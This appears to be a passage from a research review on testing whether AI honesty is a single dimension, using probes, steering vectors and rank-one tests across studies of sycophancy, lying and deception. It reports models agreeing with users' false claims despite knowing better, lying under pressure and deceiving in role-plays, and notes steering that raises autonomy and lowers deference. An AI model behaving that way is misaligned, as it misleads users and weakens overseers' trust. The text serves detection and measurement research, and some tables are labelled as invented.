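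Follow-up questions might also help detect misleading truths. Smith and colleagues propose questioning a model after it responds and checking its replies with a falsehood detector. After the model says most patients improved, a researcher could ask whether it left out anything the user would want to know. If it replies "No" while representing the placebo result as important, that reply is an ordinary lie, and a belief probe could detect it.

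## Steering as a causal test of a single dimension

A probe may detect lies accurately even if the direction it uses has no effect on what the model says, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed but pushing its needle doesn't make the car go faster. Researchers therefore use steering to test whether changing the model's activations along that direction changes its output.

The best direction for detecting a property may be a poor one for changing it, even if the model uses that property. In the earlier example where truth moved activations along (1, 0), the best probe was (1, −1) because it cancelled the effect of sentence length. Adding the probe's direction would move the activation along the truth axis, but also along an axis unrelated to truth. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart a vector's positive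 and negative examples were and how well the vector steered.

Adding a direction can also produce a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, had Google's Gemma 2 play three kinds of sycophant, who agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. Adding eight directions for each kind to a neutral run was mostly enough to cause sycophancy, recovering 86%, 98% and 40% of the change in behaviour respectively. But the model could be sycophantic without such directions, since removing them from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer.

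### Layer, strength and outcome

Steering replaces an activation h at a chosen layer with

h' = h + αv

where v is the direction and α is the strength. The result depends heavily on the layer, on α and on how the researcher measures behaviour.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, by Bajwa and Poesio (October 2026), shows that the best layer and the best method of finding a direction can differ between detection and steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, detecting sycophancy worked best at layer 19 but steering it worked best at layers 6 to 10, possibly because the model's answer is already determined by layer 19. For deception, logistic regression was best for detecting new cases and the difference in averages was best for steering. For sycophancy, the difference in averages was best for detection and a form of logistic regression was best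 for steering, perhaps because the sycophantic and candid replies differed only in their last word.

Comparing steering vectors requires a common unit of strength. *Four Bridges* (2026) reuses another team's honesty direction in a deception game with several players. Honest training examples average 2.617 along this direction and dishonest ones average −2.762, so adding 5.379 units moves the average dishonest activation to the honest average along it. Bajwa and Poesio define a steering strength of α = 1 as this distance for every vector.

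They also used two outcome measures, which often gave conflicting results. For the first, the model read a transcript under steering and answered whether the assistant in it was deceptive. They scaled the change in its answer so that 1 equals the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. For the second, the model wrote its own reply under steering, and an AI judge rated it from 1 to 10. On a set of role-plays, adding the deception vector at α = 2 raised the first measure by 0.35, but no vector at any strength moved the judge's rating by more than 1.3 points from its baseline of 6.7. The vector affected how the model judged deception more clearly than whether it deceived, and the second measure is the relevant one for claims about honest behaviour.

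### Why one dimension implies a table of rank one

Suppose a researcher has several steering vectors and measures the effect of each on several behaviours. The results form a table with a row for each vector and a column for each behaviour. If one dimension θ drives all the behaviours, a vector can change them only by changing θ. Let vector i change θ by aᵢ, and let bⱼ be how much behaviour j changes per unit of θ. For small interventions, the effect of vector i on behaviour j is

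Eᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ

Every row is then a multiple of the same list of numbers, (b₁, b₂, ...). Mathematicians say that such a table has rank one. For any two vectors and any two behaviours, it follows that

E₁₁E₂₂ = E₁₂E₂₁

because both sides equal a₁a₂b₁b₂. This is the causal counterpart of the vanishing tetrads in factor analysis.

In the invented results below, one vector comes from examples of correcting mistaken users and the other from examples of disclosing errors. The numbers are changes in the rate of each behaviour.

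| | Vector added | Correcting users | Disclosing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | Correcting | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| | Disclosing | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| **Model B** | Correcting | +0.30 | +0.02 |
| | Disclosing | +0.01 | +0.25 |

In model A, both products are 0.030 and each vector affects correcting twice as much as disclosing, which is consistent with one dimension. In model B, the products are 0.075 and 0.0002, so each vector changes something that the other barely affects. With 200 responses per condition, the difference between the products has a standard error of at most about 0.02, so model B's result is unlikely to be due to chance.

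The equation also gives a simpler test that uses only signs. If each vector increases its own behaviour, E₁₁ and E₂₂ are positive, so the two cross-effects must have the same sign. Finding that the correcting vector increases disclosure while the disclosing vector reduces correction would rule out a single dimension. The test also works for large interventions, provided that each behaviour either only rises or only falls as θ increases.

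VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, derived a related test that needs only one intervention. If a treatment affects a set of measures only through their common factor, its effect on each measure must be proportional to that measure's loading. If correcting and disclosing, each rescaled to variance 1, have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 across a model's prompts, a vector that works only through this factor should change correcting twice as much as disclosing. A vector that changes them equally isn't working only through the factor, however well a one-factor model fits the correlations. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the same logic to a life-satisfaction questionnaire and later deaths, and found strong evidence that the questions don't relate to mortality through a single factor.

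A table can have rank one even if truthfulness has more than one dimension. For small α, the effect of vᵢ on behaviour j is α(vᵢ · gⱼ), where gⱼ is the direction to which that behaviour is most sensitive. The table has rank one if all the gⱼ are parallel, as the one-dimension hypothesis claims, but also if all the researcher's vectors are parallel. Two vectors that both represent "disagree with the user" would produce a rank-one table whatever the model's structure. A higher rank is ambiguous too, because a vector that also changes tone or length can affect the behaviours through those changes.

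### Saturation and ceilings

The rank-one rule holds only while effects are proportional to the change in θ, and rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. Two behaviours could depend on the same dimension and be equally sensitive to it in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a rate p, but start at different rates, such as 50% and 5%.

| Change in log-odds | Behaviour starting at 50% | Behaviour starting at 5% |
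|---|---|---|
| Weak vector: +1 | +23 points | +8 points |
| Strong vector: +4 | +48 points | +69 points |

The weak vector seems to target the first behaviour and the strong vector the second, although both move the same dimension. When the effects are measured as proportions, the two products are about 0.16 and 0.04, so the table fails the test. In log-odds, the rows are (1, 1) and (4, 4), so the table has rank one again.

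Researchers can limit the problem by keeping α small and choosing tests on which the unsteered model behaves honestly roughly 20% to 80% of the time. Converting rates to log-odds helps only if the response follows a logistic curve, and log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports a 60% honesty rate with its honesty vector at full strength and suggests the effect may saturate at some strengths.

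### What else a vector might change

A large push in any direction can disrupt a model, so every steering experiment needs a control that uses random vectors of the same length. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models along vectors for about 50 behaviours and had an AI judge score each response on 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The median significant side effect of a behaviour vector was 0.20 to 0.25.

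Steering can seem to change a trait when it is partly making the text less coherent. Bajwa and Poesio found that one vector at strength α = 1 raised a judge's sycophancy rating on maths questions from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10. But the judge's coherence rating fell from 9.2 at α = 0.5 to 4.2 at α = 1 and 1 at α = 2, so some of the apparent sycophancy may have been incoherent text. Ong and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting α to a range in which the unsteered model could predict the steered text almost as well as usual and the text did not become repetitive.

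The table should also include effects on unrelated tasks, because a vector that impairs arithmetic would make a model worse at correcting wrong sums, regardless of its effect on honesty. Tone is another possible confound. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025), a preliminary study, found that a sycophancy vector was most similar to a vector for extraversion, so an AI judge could mistake livelier writing for sycophancy.

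An honesty vector may also just make a model refuse or disagree more often. A vector that causes refusals would raise the standard MASK score without producing any honest answers. Some researchers check for this by testing whether the vector has a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction. However, Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusals, so researchers have to count refusals directly.

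### A dominant pattern that isn't honesty

In Ong and colleagues' table, a single pattern, running from elaborate to terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance in all three models. Vectors at the elaborate end made models volunteer suggestions and give examples, while those at the terse end made answers shorter. Someone who had tested only a few honesty-related behaviours might have mistaken this pattern for a general honesty dimension.

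The 64% partly reflects how much easier some behaviours are to move than others. When Ong and colleagues gave every behaviour equal weight, they estimated 4.6 to 4.9 effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled tables. The signs of the cross-effects also count against a single dimension. Among pairs of behaviours where both cross-effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. One dimension can't produce this result, because Ong and colleagues used only vectors that increased the behaviour they were meant to increase.

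The steering effects were also structured very differently from ordinary variation between responses. When the judge scored unsteered responses on the same 67 behaviours, the largest component explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. A factor analysis of a model's normal behaviour can therefore miss a dimension that dominates its response to steering.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found steering effects closer to rank one. It tested vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference, and all five mainly increased autonomy and reduced deference. The persistence vector moved autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence by only 0.52. But the vectors differed in the kind of action they caused. The autonomy vector increased the share of the model's tool calls that ran code from 0% to 48%, while under the tool-use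 vector 88% of the calls were web searches. Coarse measures can therefore make several dimensions look like one. An honesty test that records only "honest" or "dishonest" could hide a similar difference between fabricating and concealing.

### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, September 2025, since revised) measured how steering with the vector for one of three related behaviours affects the other two. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, even though it answers correctly when asked neutrally. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true claim. Praise means exaggerated compliments to the user, whether or not the claim is true. The researchers used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and computed each behaviour's vector as a difference in average activations.

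In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. Their cosine then fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose moderately from layer 30. The model seems to represent agreement in general first and only later distinguish agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer.

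Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each vector at one layer at a time. The table gives average changes across layers, in percentage points. A layer counts as selective if the target behaviour changed by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as any other behaviour. (Cross-effects below one point count as one.)

| Model | Vector | Change in its own behaviour | Largest change in another | Selective layers |
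|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

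These figures are far from rank one. For the two kinds of agreement in Qwen3-30B, the product of the own effects is 16.6 × 8.7 = 144, while the product of the cross-effects is at most 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.4.

However, the experiment could have missed a shared agreement dimension, because the unsteered model already agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Adding the sycophancy vector could therefore hardly raise genuine agreement, and subtracting the genuine-agreement vector, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did, could hardly lower sycophantic agreement. A single agreement dimension would have produced much the same results. The experiment is better evidence against a single correctness dimension, which would have made the model reject true claims as it began to accept false ones.

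A harder test, based on TruthfulQA, left more room for change because the model already agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs. The sycophancy vector still affected sycophancy 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour, but the genuine-agreement vector affected genuine agreement only 2.9 times as much. The two behaviours are therefore partly separable. In longer conversations where users pressed a false belief, the sycophancy vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier and the genuine-agreement vector 0.02 turns earlier. The vectors increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

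Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the directions for two behaviours from the vector for the third, then steered with the remainder. This still changed mainly the third behaviour. Each behaviour therefore has a specific component, though the three could also share one.

The separation between praise and agreement is harder to attribute to ceiling effects, because both praise and sycophantic agreement had room to increase. But praise need not be dishonest. A model can sincerely call a question insightful, or flatter a user and then correct the user's arithmetic. This separation shows that sycophancy has more than one dimension, but it is little evidence about whether lying, fabricating and concealing also have more than one.

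### Testing both sides of a question

A steering vector that reduces agreement with false claims may also reduce agreement with true ones. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this by having users take opposite positions in separate conversations, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". The same method distinguishes sycophancy from a stable opinion. Llama-3-8B had a preference for books over films, since it agreed 90% of the time that books are better and usually disagreed with the reverse. On topics such as cats versus dogs, it agreed with both sides.

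Buchan took the difference between average activations for disagreeing and agreeing at layer 8 and added it during generation. At α = 2, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%, from a baseline of 93%, and agreement with true statements on settled facts fell by 14%, from 96%. A test that used only false statements would have missed this second effect, because the model almost never agreed with them even without steering. When a random direction was tested on some of the questions, the two reductions differed by only 7 percentage points, compared with 75 for the real vector.

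The unequal reductions rule out a vector that suppresses all agreement equally, but they don't rule out a single agreement dimension. In log-odds, the two falls are roughly 4.8 and 1.6, which would fit one dimension if sycophantic agreement were three times as sensitive to it as agreement with true statements. This vector gives only one row of the table, so ruling out a single dimension would require a second vector with a different ratio. The ratio did depend on the prompt. Agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70% with a neutral prompt and half the strength, compared with a fall of only 3% when the prompt asked for a friend's casual opinion.

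The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different subspaces, but the steering vector overlapped about equally with both. Buchan concludes that a distinction can be read from activations even when steering them cannot control it. Results from Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. Buchan steered at an early layer, where Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement share a direction, and used a contrast between agreeing and disagreeing, which did not separate the two kinds. A vector that contrasts them at a later layer might be more specific.

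### Steering towards honesty

Attempts to steer models towards honesty date back to at least 2023. In inference-time intervention, Li and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and then shifted the outputs of the heads whose probes were most accurate. According to Bajwa and Poesio, shifting along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers steered much better than the two alternatives, one of which was the probe's own direction. *Representation Engineering* (2023) extracted an honesty vector by giving a model true statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest. The vector distinguished the two instructions in over 90% of held-out examples, and the researchers also used such vectors to make models more or less honest.

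*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested honesty vectors on several situations at once, applying three steering methods to Llama-3.3-70B on MASK's six kinds of pressure. The overall honesty score rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. Gains were largest where the model knew the facts or the prompt supplied them, and smaller for made-up statistics. A single dimension that affected every kind of lie to a different degree could produce this pattern, but so could several dimensions if the vector had a component along each. All six situations involve lying under pressure, so the test leaves out invented citations and hidden errors.

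*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) offers the best evidence of a shared cause. Pandey ranked the attention heads in 12 models by how differently they responded to true and false claims, once when the claim was a user's opinion and once when it stood alone. The two rankings had 40% to 87% of their top heads in common. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

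Pandey also tested whether removing the direction for sycophancy or lying affects the other behaviour. In versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B trained to be less sycophantic, removing the sycophancy direction reduced the measured gap for lying by 18% and 54% respectively. Removing the lying direction reduced sycophancy by 22% and 42%. These results are evidence against completely separate mechanisms, but a rank-one test would also require measuring each direction's effect on its own behaviour in the same models and on the same scale.

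The shared signal may also reflect whether the claim is wrong rather than whether the model is being honest, since both directions come from contrasting false claims with true ones. Pandey similarly concludes that the model registers the error and agrees anyway. When Meta updated Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Models can therefore behave very differently while detecting errors in much the same way. This may also explain why Ying and colleagues, who measured activations during the answer rather than just before it as Pandey did, found poor transfer between factual truth and sycophantic lies.

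Other steering studies fill in only part of the table. Bajwa and Poesio reported each vector's effect only on the behaviour it targets. Ying and colleagues measured steering's effects only on factual questions, and Luikham mainly compared deception in two settings, rather than different kinds of dishonesty.

### Filling in the table

A direct test would use one model, four behaviours (giving in to mistaken users, lying under pressure, inventing sources and hiding errors) and a separate steering vector for each. Each behaviour needs a matching case where the honest response looks like the dishonest one, such as agreeing with a user who is right. Otherwise the vectors might all encode disagreement rather than honesty. The researcher would code refusals separately and choose prompts on which the unsteered model is sometimes honest and sometimes dishonest.

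The estimated table will never have exactly rank one, because every cell contains noise. For a fair comparison, the researcher could fit a rank-one table and a rank-two table to half of the prompts, then check which better predicts the effects on the other half. If the rank-two table predicts better, the researcher should check whether the second pattern separates kinds of dishonesty or only long answers from short ones. Repeating the test with several sets of training examples for each vector would help, since a quirk of one set is unlikely to recur in all of them.

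The test needs 4,000 responses, with 200 for each of the sixteen combinations of vector and behaviour and each of the four unsteered baselines. Adding random vectors and several steering strengths might raise that to 40,000, less than a third of the 128,000 that Ong and colleagues generated for each of their models.
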